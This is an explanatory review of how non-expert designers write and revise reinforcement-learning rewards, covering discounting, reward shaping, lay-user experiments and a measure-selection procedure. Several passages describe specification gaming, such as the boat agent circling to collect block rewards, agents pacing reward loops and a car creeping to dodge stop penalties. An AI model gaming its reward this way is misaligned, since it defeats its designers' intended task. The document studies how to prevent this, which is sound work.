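# How Non-Experts Revise Reward Functions: Outcome Measures, Observed Behaviour and Drift

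## Reward functions and the cycle of revision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A fixed rule, the reward function, computes the reward from what has just happened. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour, often over millions of steps, to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, data-centre cooling and fine-tuning language models.

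The designer of a reward function has to express an aim in numbers, and the first attempt seldom works. So the designer trains an agent, looks at what it does, changes the reward function and trains again. Most of what researchers know about this cycle comes from watching specialists, but the people with the aims are often not specialists. A doctor who wants a program to dose insulin, or a health official who wants one to set lockdown rules, may know a great deal about what a good result looks like but nothing about reinforcement learning.

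### Reward and return on a small grid

In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time, going north, south, east or west, and the run ends when it reaches the goal square. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing a move on each square. A trajectory is the full sequence of squares and moves in one run. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the return is the total over the trajectory. The learning algorithm tries to raise the average return over the trajectories that a policy produces.

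Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use this grid for an exercise in writing a reward function that gets the agent to the goal in the least time. A reward of -1 for every step until the goal works. From five squares away, the direct route has a return of -5, and a route with one step back and one step forward has a return of -7. The return is minus the time taken, so the agent can raise it only by arriving sooner.

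A reward function that looks more encouraging gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The direct route earns 5, and then the run ends. An agent that repeatedly steps forward and back earns 1 every two moves for as long as the run lasts, or 100 after 200 moves. The return counts only steps towards the goal, so an agent can increase it without limit by repeating those steps and never reaching the goal.

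Designers usually also discount, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $G(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full. Only severe discounting stops the +1 reward from favouring endless stepping back and forth over finishing. On the square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth $\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds 1 once $\gamma$ passes about 0.62. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an ordinary setting, stepping back and forth is worth about 50.

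The discount factor also has effects that are easy to overlook. Knox considers a driving program that acts ten times a second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead keeps a hundredth, so anything that happens a minute ahead hardly counts.

### Why hints can change the best behaviour

The +1 reward fails because it rewards a way of reaching the goal instead of reaching the goal itself. A third candidate, 0 for a step towards the goal and -1 for any other, does get the agent to the goal. But it works only as long as the designer is right about which steps lead there, and someone has to rewrite it if the goal moves. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, summarise the standard textbook advice as a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

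If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent that starts out moving at random may never find anything to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for steps along the way to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. But the agent learns from the total reward, and the behaviour that earns the most may not be the behaviour that does the task best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted a fast finish and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was then to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

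Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer gives each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential on the grid is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, a step towards the goal adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1. Going back and forth therefore earns no net bonus. Every route from a given start to the goal collects the same total bonus, so the fastest route remains the best. A non-expert is unlikely to know about this guarantee, and Knox cautions that people often overlook the assumptions behind it.

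### The reward and the designer's standard

Two different yardsticks are in play by now. The agent learns from the reward. The designer judges the result by something else, such as whether the boat finished the race. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation formal. In their framework one function supplies the rewards that drive learning, and a distinct "fitness function" scores the agent's whole history from outside. The best reward function is then the one whose agent ends up with the highest fitness. In the notation that later papers use, this is the reward design problem:

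$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

A learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy in the environment $M$ using a reward function $R$ from the set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$. The true performance measure $F$ is the designer's own standard for scoring that policy. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over randomness in training, and $R^{*}$ is a candidate with the highest average.

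$R$ need not resemble $F$, and Singh and colleagues built a case in which it should not. Their agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They searched through 3,240 reward functions, testing each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. A simple reward function that gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise did very badly. The best one also took thirst into account, giving -0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and -0.01 when it was only hungry. The benefit depended on the sizes of the rewards. Some reward functions kept the agent from being thirsty for far more of its life but yielded less fitness.

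This partly contradicts the rule about measuring outcomes. The rule concerns what the reward specifies, whereas the formula includes the learner, $\mathcal{A}$, and so depends on what that learner manages to do with the reward in limited time. A hint can therefore be worth including for that learner, but not necessarily for others. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found on a version of the same grid that a reward which works well with one learning setup can fail with another.

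The formula also assumes that $F$ exists in a usable form. In a simulated benchmark it does, because its creators wrote it. A designer with a new task may not have one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on agents for a racing game, notes that writing down a measure of success can raise much the same difficulties as writing the reward, when success is too vague or too complex to express as a number. For many non-experts, $F$ is probably just the ability to look at a run and tell whether it is what they wanted.

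### What makes a reward aligned

One can also judge a reward function without training an agent. Every reward function ranks trajectories from highest return to lowest, and the designer has a ranking too. Knox defines a reward function as aligned if its ranking matches the designer's, both for single trajectories and for gambles between them.

A reward function can rank individual outcomes correctly and still be misaligned if it ranks gambles between them wrongly. Suppose a car can arrive safely, stay parked or crash, and the returns are 10, 0 and -50. Most people would rank the three outcomes in that order. But a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an average return of 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. The reward is therefore misaligned for a designer who would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten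 chance of a crash. With these returns, driving has the higher average until the risk of a crash reaches one in six. If the designer would accept a risk of at most one in a thousand, the return for a crash has to be -9,990.

Some definitions of alignment leave out gambles. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it follows a given preference order over trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, score a similar property by ranking 500 trajectories under the candidate reward and under the true one, then computing how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical to -1 for reversed. This score is useful in research, where the true reward is known, but a designer in the field has no reference ranking and has to supply the judgements personally.

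A reward can be aligned without solving the reward design problem, or the reverse. A reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else may be perfectly aligned, yet teach the robot nothing because it never finishes the task by accident. A reward full of hints may train a robot that does well by the designer's standard today, even though the behaviour that earns the highest return is something like the boat's circling, which a better learning algorithm would find. When designers revise a reward, they are often moving between these two problems.

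### One turn of the cycle

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, divides the cycle into stages. It is mainly about language models as reward designers, but the stages apply equally well to people. Its running example is a robot arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds.

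The designer first proposes a reward, here the sum of three terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it in place. Because training takes a lot of computation, the designer then checks that the code runs and, if recordings of earlier attempts exist, that the reward ranks the successes above the failures. After that, the learning algorithm trains a policy, either from scratch or starting from an earlier one.

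Next the designer measures how often the trained policy succeeds and watches what it does. A score of 0.4, meaning four successful holds in ten attempts, shows that something is wrong but little else. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), whose system *Eureka* uses a language model to write and revise reward code, don't rely on the score alone, partly because it doesn't show why a reward works or fails. A rollout, a recorded run of the trained policy, might show that the arm lifts the cube to the right height but drops it at once. The designer can then raise the weight on holding and repeat the cycle.

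Weights are the easiest thing to change, but Ma and colleagues show their system also altering a setting inside a term, replacing a term's mathematical form, and adding a new term. The designer can also change the outcome measures, for instance by counting seconds at the target height instead of recording only whether the cube got there. The environment may need to change too, because an agent that has only seen the cube in one spot has had no reason to learn about others. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task. Finally, the designer can change the learning setup, which includes the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. The discount factor, $\gamma$, belongs partly to the task and partly to the algorithm, and changing it alone can change the best behaviour. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one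 step later, the agent does better to wait only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Having so many adjustable parts makes failures hard to diagnose. A robot arm that never lifts the cube may have a bad reward function, or a good one but too little training, and the two can look the same on video.

### Why people work this way

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 22 of whom (92%) had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Knox reports the same for all eight autonomous-driving papers whose authors described their process by email. Ma and colleagues, citing the practitioner survey, report that 89% considered their rewards sub-optimal. These samples are small and include only specialists. They show that the cycle is normal practice but don't establish that it works.

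It is probably popular partly because nobody has taught these people anything else. In the standard textbook, Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure is available. They also found no documented method for judging which of two reward functions is better. By their informal account, designers look at the trained policies, form an opinion of them, and think about which part of the reward might be causing any problems.

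Each turn of the cycle also requires a round of training and a fresh set of rollouts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that both can be expensive or risky on a physical robot or in a slow simulator. When a turn takes long enough, people try to get more out of each one, for example by collecting a larger batch of human judgements before the next update. This takes more of the designer's time too.

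### What a non-expert lacks and what a non-expert knows

Shi and Knox describe reward design as still largely restricted to experts, who are supposed to have a feel for how rewards add up. The +1 reward on the grid comes from grading each move by itself and giving a point for getting closer. The problem shows only when one adds up the points over a whole run. Training in the field protects only weakly against this, since most of the 30 trained participants whom Booth and colleagues observed graded situations one by one in the same way. Earlier work they cite found the same habit in non-experts who taught agents by giving feedback.

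Learning to tell why training fails is probably harder. Suppose a newcomer writes the correct reward for the grid, -1 per step, and the agent still wanders after a short training run. The agent only needs more training, but the obvious fix is to add a bonus for each step in the right direction. Stepping back and then forward again loses 2 points and earns the bonus once, so any bonus above 2 replaces an aligned reward with one that favours never reaching the goal.

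However, a non-expert may have the knowledge of $F$, including the gambles, that the formula takes as given. A doctor can say how many hours of slightly high blood sugar are preferable to one dangerous low, while an engineer would have to guess. Non-experts may also find it easier to write the numbers than specialists have assumed. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI training could specify simple reward functions about as well as they could specify goals.

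## How well people without training write and read rewards

A small experiment found that newcomers can specify simple rewards about as well as goals. Rani and colleagues recruited 15 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to write objectives for simulated robots. Ten of them had never taken a course on AI. One robot moved a suitcase around a workspace, another stacked blocks, and the third, a self-driving car, had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged.

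Each task involved six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. Participants watched a video of the robot's behaviour and wrote an objective to reproduce it, once as a goal and once as a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that had to be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table with a score for each pairing of a fact and an action. For example, entering 50 for the pairing of "the robot is holding the suitcase" and the action that ended the task gave the robot 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

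### What counted as correct

Rani and colleagues checked goals and rewards differently. They compared each list of goals with the correct list. For each reward table, they ran a planning algorithm to find the behaviour with the highest return, and accepted the table if that behaviour matched the video. Participants could therefore use any numbers that led to the right behaviour.

| Version of the study | People | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
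|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, participants got 21 of 45 rewards right but only 8 of 45 goals. Their usual mistake with goals was to describe the steps of the behaviour instead of its end, by listing facts that were true only partway through the video. For example, someone might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts it down at the end, so no plan can make the whole list true.

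The same habit often does no harm in a reward table, because delivering the suitcase may still be the best behaviour even if picking it up earns a few points. Of the 21 correct tables, 16 contained more scores than necessary, which Rani and colleagues call overspecification. Another four were too loose, so the behaviour in the video only tied for best. Rani and colleagues still counted these as correct, though their definition would also make a table of zeros correct for any behaviour. They counted an incomplete list of goals as wrong. Without the four loose tables, the success rate for rewards drops to 38%, still about twice the rate for goals.

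That advantage shrank to one answer out of 15 (73% against 67%) when the researchers changed the videos to show which facts became false along the way. People misreading the videos probably caused much of the poor result for goals in the main study. In the third version, participants scored facts without pairing them with actions. Rani and colleagues conclude from the equal results that having actions in the table helps people write rewards. This is doubtful, since people got more rewards right in this version than in the main study, where the table included actions, although the two versions used different sets of tasks.

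These results support rough parity at most, and performance was modest. Even in the better versions, about a third of the rewards were wrong in tasks with no more than seven facts.

### Effort, confidence and reading

Rewards took longer to write than goals, 149 seconds on average against 82, and participants rated them as more mentally demanding (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale). The statistical tests treat 45 answers from 15 people as independent, so they overstate the certainty, but the gaps are large. Most participants (87%) found goals easier. In a pilot, one person said of the reward table, "I'm very bad at this." Perceived difficulty was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants in the main study did better with rewards than with goals.

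A separate group of 15 people read goals and rewards instead of writing them, and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour each would produce. They were correct 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing, and took about the same time on both. Reading a reward was thus much easier than writing one. But choosing among three videos is also easier than imagining everything an agent might do, which a designer who has just written a reward must do without a list of options.

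The experiment measured participants' first drafts but not their revisions, because nobody saw a trained agent and then changed a score. Participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen, whereas a designer usually has to work out what the behaviour should be.

Mistakes in the rewards were also less likely to cause failures in these tasks, because nothing happened by chance and, as Rani and colleagues note, the agents could not get stuck in loops. If a robot could have put the suitcase down and picked it up again for more points, some of the 16 overspecified tables might have failed.

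### Rewarding an agent while it learns

In older research, people taught agents more directly. They watched the agent and gave it positive or negative feedback as it acted, and the learning algorithm used that feedback as the reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake by dragging the mouse to send rewards between -1 and 1. All but one succeeded. Not all of them were novices, since they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

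Participants used some rewards to encourage or guide Sophie, but the algorithm credited every reward to what had already happened. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making mostly mistakes. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Fifteen of the 18 also rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf, evidently to show Sophie what to pick up next, since the reward made no sense as feedback on anything Sophie had done. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that even ordinary feedback is ambiguous, because it arrives late and may refer to one action or to a whole sequence.

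People adapted to some extent. They gave more rewards once they saw that the rewards were helping, and many stopped attaching them to particular objects when doing so seemed to make no difference.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied how mostly positive feedback affects an algorithm that adds it up. They took recordings of 19 people training a simulated car to climb a hill and modelled each trainer's rewards. They then trained new agents on these models with different discount factors, γ. At γ = 1, where future rewards count in full, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance. The agents never reached the top, even though they collected more of the predicted human reward than agents with low discount factors.

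Those people had originally taught an agent that considered only the immediate reward, so they had no chance to adapt to a more far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which online participants taught a robot to cross a grid of 30 squares. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors throughout, and robots with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. Trainers of the most far-sighted robots switched to giving mostly punishment, but this was often not enough. Of 42 trainers, 35 gave rewards that added up to a positive total around at least one loop, and an agent at γ = 1 would follow such a loop forever instead of finishing.

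At γ = 0 the agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward. It never adds rewards together, so a reward works as approval of one move, which is roughly what the trainer intended. But the agent learns only which moves to make, not where they lead, and the trainer has to manage every step. Knox and Stone also tried sending the robot back to the start after it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer ended its rewards. Far-sighted robots could then learn the task. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, and none with γ below 0.9 did. But this success depended on a grid small enough for the algorithm to keep recalculating the value of every square. Performance fell again with a method better suited to large tasks, which mostly updates squares near the robot.

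### Why adding up comments misleads

A likely explanation for these results is that people use rewards to communicate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe an owner who wants a dog to follow a garden path into the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that takes the biscuits as a sign of what the owner wants will go inside, but one that only wants biscuits will pace back and forth, like the agent with the +1 reward on the grid.

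Scolding the dog for turning back may not solve the problem. Suppose a biscuit is worth 1 and a scolding -0.5. A step back and a step forward then earn 0.5 together. On the last square before the house, going in earns 1 and ends the run. At γ = 0.99, pacing forever from that square is worth (-0.5 + 0.99)/(1 - 0.99²), or about 25. Going in is better only if γ is below about 0.82. The owner can fix this by making the scolding outweigh the biscuit, or by giving a biscuit only at the door.

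Ho and colleagues also describe a learner that treats feedback as evidence. It considers the possible policies the teacher might have in mind and updates their probabilities:

$$P(\pi^{*} \mid h) \propto P(\pi^{*}) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^{*})$$

$\pi^{*}$ is the policy the teacher wants, $h$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback after action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. A biscuit for a step forward makes policies that include this step more probable. The tenth biscuit for the same step barely changes these probabilities, because the learner is already nearly sure. For a learner that maximises reward, the tenth biscuit is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting.

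Ho and colleagues asked 39 online participants to respond to 24 single moves by virtual dogs, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, to see what kind of learner people have in mind. Thirty-six participants created at least one loop of moves that would give a reward-maximising dog a net reward. For loops that mixed scolding and praise, the researchers relied on the participants' own answers about whether a dog would prefer the mixture to nothing, so many people rewarded loops that they themselves thought a dog would enjoy. The largest group, 16 people, tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Another 15 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones.

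People also seem to interpret the punishment of others as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Seeing the failure is not enough

In a later experiment by Ho and colleagues, 180 people spent ten simulated days training dogs that actually learned from their feedback, and could earn a bonus for good results. Some dogs treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and others maximised reward. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising dogs often paced along it without entering the house. Their trainers saw this but did not reduce rewards for steps on the path any more than the other trainers did. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished missteps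 succeeded with every learning algorithm, which showed that the task was possible. A repeat with another 180 people, in which the dogs made no random moves, gave similar results.

Of the experiments with lay people described here, this one comes closest to testing revision. Participants could see the failure, had repeated chances to correct it and had money at stake, but most did not find the correction. But they could only react to one move at a time. Someone revising a written reward can see all the numbers together and change several at once, so the result may not fully apply to that task.

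Participants probably had little difficulty seeing how well the dog was doing. In an earlier experiment, in which a dog improved on a fixed schedule, their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true values. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate, at 0.44. This is a problem for anyone revising a reward, because they have to judge improvement to decide whether the last change helped.

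### Recent studies

Newer studies with lay participants mostly give them tasks other than writing rewards. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), language models wrote the rewards, and paid participants watched videos and rated how well the agents followed a written description. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of simulated robots, and an algorithm learned a reward from the ratings and trained a new agent on it. The researchers used 200-step clips because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour. The clips came from earlier training runs, so participants were not correcting an agent that their own ratings had produced.

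*InterPReT* (2026) comes closer to a full cycle. Its analysis covers 34 people who taught a simulated car to drive. They could test the car as often as they liked, with a minimum of four tests before submitting it. But they taught by demonstration, which depends on the teacher's own skill. Some could not reliably finish the track and demonstrated it in sections.

Direct comparisons between experts and non-experts are rare and small. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) compared input from 12 people on a university campus with input from the researchers. Both groups guided a simulated robot arm through example movements, from which it learned quantities that a reward could use. The campus users saw what the arm had learned only after finishing all three tasks, so this study too measured a first attempt. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*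 (2025) proposed a method for combining feedback from several non-experts of differing reliability, but tested it on simulated feedback.

### Dividing the work between person and software

These results suggest that an interface should ask people what the outcome should be and whether a given run is good, and let software add up the rewards. A person could list the facts that should hold at the end, and the program could check that they can all be true together, which would catch many of the mistakes with goals in the main study by Rani and colleagues. The program could then write a reward function that gives a reward only when the task ends with every listed fact true. Rewarding each fact separately would be riskier, because discounting might make it worthwhile to stop early with only some of them true. A list of final facts can't express everything, such as a detour the designer wants the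 robot to take, so the interface still needs some way to reward what happens along the way.

When people give feedback on single steps, the software should treat it as evidence about the right behaviour, as the learner in the formula above does, and should not take the exact numbers literally. Although the participants of Ho and colleagues had a continuous scale, 79% of their responses fell on or next to one of its five labelled points. A participant who gave a score of 1 probably meant "biscuit", not twice as much as 0.5. Guidance about what to do next needs a separate control, because people will otherwise send it as a reward. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, when judging whole runs, people found rating one at a time less demanding and frustrating than choosing between two.

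The software also has to help people diagnose problems, because they can watch an agent exploit a loop without seeing which rewards cause it. It could play back the loop with a running total of the rewards and offer either to reduce the reward for the steps or to increase the penalty for going back. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the project page for the cake-baking research, recommends that an agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object before picking it up. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards. The robot carries out a movement based on its current reward, says "This is how I think I should do it", and names what it does not understand. The person then demonstrates only that part.

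Having a language model write the whole reward is also risky. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the reward it wrote was often no better aligned than one written without any description. Their method has language models define a few measurable quantities, such as the share of the population in critical condition during a pandemic, and then sets their weights from judgements about imagined outcomes. This leaves a person to make the decisions that require knowledge of the task. But the judgements in their experiments came from simulations and a language model, so it is still unknown how well a doctor or health official would make them.

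## From what the designer wants to a first reward

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for non-experts in which a person states the aims, says what causes what and answers questions about imagined results, while algorithms choose the terms of the reward and fit the weights. The output is a linear reward function, which multiplies each outcome measure by its weight and adds up the products. The paper reports no experiment or user study, so it is unknown how well non-experts can follow the procedure. But other researchers have tested people on several of the steps, and a small example is enough to check the mathematics. The example here is a car that chooses its own route through a city.

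### Asking why each aim matters

The designer first lists every aim that comes to mind, such as avoiding traffic, roadworks and tolls, saving fuel, and driving safely and smoothly. The designer then asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until reaching aims that matter for their own sake. Traffic and roadworks matter because they take time, and tolls and fuel because they cost money. Safe driving prevents collisions, and smooth driving spares the passengers discomfort. This leaves four fundamental aims: less time, less money, fewer collisions and less discomfort.

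This step comes from value-focused thinking, an approach to decisions that Ralph Keeney set out in a 1992 book. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney argues that it is backward to look for options before working out what one cares about, because options are only a means. The same reasoning applies to a learning agent, which may find options that nobody has considered. For example, a penalty for traffic would keep the car off a busy road even when that road is the fastest.

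A designer can keep asking why an aim matters. Saving time matters because the passenger has to get to work, and getting to work matters because the passenger wants to keep a job. *Value-Focused Thinking*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book, explains that an end in one decision can be a means in another. An aim fits a decision when the options include everything the decision-maker could do about it. There are many ways to keep a job besides choosing a good route, so saving time is a sensible aim for this car.

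Forgetting aims is probably a bigger problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their aims for decisions that mattered to them. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the aims they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing aims almost as important as those they had listed. Asking why each aim matters does little to recover missing ones, because it starts from the aims already listed. A designer who has not thought of noise in residential streets won't discover it by asking why tolls matter.

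*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, a later paper by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), compared several ways to help people list more of their aims. The most effective were giving people category names and challenging them to do better while warning them that important aims were missing. Neither lowered the quality of the aims. A program for designing rewards could easily do both. For the car, it could ask in turn about passengers, other road users, residents and the owner, and then tell the designer that most people miss several aims on their first try.

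A conversation may also help people who don't yet know what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a system in which a language model asks a person to reflect on a value and define it, then learns a personal reward model from the answers. They tested it in two studies with 30 participants. One study was about ethical choices by self-driving cars. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the whole conversation. One language model plays the person with the aims and another the facilitator, and they identify which aims people might have and which of those the available data can measure. This saves effort, but it may miss something that only the real person would have mentioned.

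### Finding something to measure

A designer can't put an aim such as less discomfort into a reward function without a way to measure it. Shi and Knox suggest measuring time by trip duration in seconds, money by trip cost in dollars, discomfort by a passenger satisfaction score, and collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). The last of these is only a rough measure of collisions. Peak acceleration rises when hard braking prevents a crash, but barely changes when a vehicle knocks over a cyclist at walking pace.

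The paper offers a remedy for each of three common problems:

| Problem | Remedy | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measures the aim | Break it into more concrete aims | Split discomfort into hard braking, sharp turns and noise |
| The measure is not available during training | Use something that causes it | Count stops, because a simulator has no passengers to ask |
| The agent could game the measure | Add more measures, so that gaming them all takes roughly the right behaviour | Combine stops, peak acceleration and satisfaction |

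Adding measures to the reward may not prevent gaming, because the agent maximises a weighted sum and need not do well on every measure. Suppose the car also controls its speed, and learns to creep towards red lights so that it never quite stops. If creeping avoids 10 points in penalties for stops but loses 3 points for passenger satisfaction, the car's total reward still rises by 7 points. The added measures prevent gaming only if their weights are large enough for the losses to outweigh the gain.

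### Choosing a cheap set of measures

The designer may now have more measures than the reward needs, some of them expensive and some largely repeating others. Shi and Knox deal with this by drawing a graph with an arrow from each measure to the measures it affects. The designer gives each measure a cost, which can reflect the effort of collecting it or its poor quality, and marks the measures the reward must account for.

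For the car, suppose these are trip cost and passenger discomfort. (Trip time can go straight into the reward, because a clock measures it for almost nothing.) The graph has five measures:

| Measure | Direct causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | none | 1 |
| Traffic | none | 5 |
| Stops | traffic | 2 |
| Trip cost | distance, stops | 3 |
| Discomfort | stops | 8 |

The designer does not have to select trip cost and discomfort directly. The paper counts a measure as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes and all of its direct causes are covered. A measure without causes must therefore be selected.

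Directly selecting trip cost and discomfort costs 3 + 8 = 11. Stops cover discomfort, so selecting stops and trip cost is also complete, at a cost of 5. Selecting distance and stops costs only 3 and is complete too, because together they also cover trip cost.

One can show that no lower-cost selection works by treating the graph as a network of pipes. Water enters at the measures without causes, follows the arrows, and leaves at trip cost and discomfort. Each measure's capacity equals its cost, and the arrows have no limit. Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers the required measures exactly when it blocks every route through the network. If a required measure is not covered, it is not in the selection and one of its causes is also not covered. The same holds for that cause, and so on back to a measure without causes, so these uncovered measures form an open route.

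In this network, 1 unit of water can flow through distance to trip cost, and 2 units can flow through traffic and stops to discomfort. Any selection that blocks all the routes must therefore have a total capacity of at least 3. Distance and stops have a total capacity of exactly 3, so they are the best choice. The blocking set with the smallest total capacity is called the minimum cut, and by a standard theorem its capacity always equals the largest possible flow. Ordinary algorithms find both quickly, even in graphs too large to solve by hand.

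The designer still has to draw the arrows, and the graph can't contain loops. Where two measures affect each other, Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from the one the designer can measure first. They also describe a rougher method for designers who don't know all the costs or causes, which starts from the required measures and replaces expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total fits a budget.

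### What the graph can miss

The definition of coverage assumes that the graph lists every cause. The example has no arrow from tolls to trip cost, so distance and stops count as covering trip cost even though neither measures tolls. With a reward based on time, distance and stops, the car would take a toll road whenever it was a little faster, however high the toll. The designer thought of tolls at the start but overlooked them once "avoid tolls" became "less money".

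Adding the missing arrow can change the best selection. If tracking tolls costs 3, then covering trip cost through its causes means tracking both distance and tolls, which costs 4 in total. Measuring trip cost directly costs 3, so the cheapest selection becomes stops and trip cost.

It is hard to be sure that a list of causes is complete, because the agent's own behaviour affects most results. Sharp turns cause discomfort too, and the car could avoid stops by taking a winding road. A designer thinking about ordinary commuting may leave turns out of the graph, since few commuters go far out of their way to avoid a traffic light, but the car might do so once the reward penalises stops.

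Even if the designer lists all the causes that together determine the result, the reward uses a weighted sum of them, which may not follow the result closely. For example, if a third stop within a minute is much more unpleasant than the first, a fixed penalty per stop will rank some trips wrongly.

This step can also reverse the first one. Asking why leads the designer from means to ends, but the causes of an outcome are often easier to measure than the outcome itself, so choosing whatever is easiest to measure may lead back to means. Shi and Knox criticise reward shaping because it builds in people's ideas about how to do a task. A penalty for stops does this too.

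Mixing means and ends also causes problems. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers on value-focused thinking, warns against scoring means alongside fundamental aims because this counts the same thing twice. When the chosen measures are stops and trip cost, the penalty for a stop should reflect only discomfort, since trip cost already includes the extra fuel. A designer who also considers fuel when setting that penalty will make the car avoid stops too much. It is safer to reward the result itself whenever the training setup can measure it, and to reward its causes only when it can't.

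### Fitting weights with imagined trips

Suppose the reward has two terms, minutes saved and dollars saved. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of trips unchanged, so only their ratio matters. We can therefore draw the two weights as an arrow at an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees. At 0 degrees only money counts, and at 90 degrees only time counts. In between, a minute is worth $\tan\theta$ dollars, so at 45 degrees it is worth one dollar.

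To find the angle, the program asks the designer to compare two imagined trips. Suppose trip A takes ten minutes less than trip B and costs $10 more. If the designer prefers B, a minute is worth less than a dollar, so the angle is below 45 degrees. With any number of terms, preferring A to B means that

$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \geq 0$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the outcomes of the two trips. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each answer adds another boundary, and the true weights lie in the region that satisfies all of them, provided that every answer is right.

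Suppose that ten minutes are really worth $5 to the designer, which corresponds to 26.6 degrees. Each question below splits the remaining range of angles in half:

| Would you pay this much to save ten minutes? | Answer | Remaining angles |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | no | 0° to 45° |
| $4.14 | yes | 22.5° to 45° |
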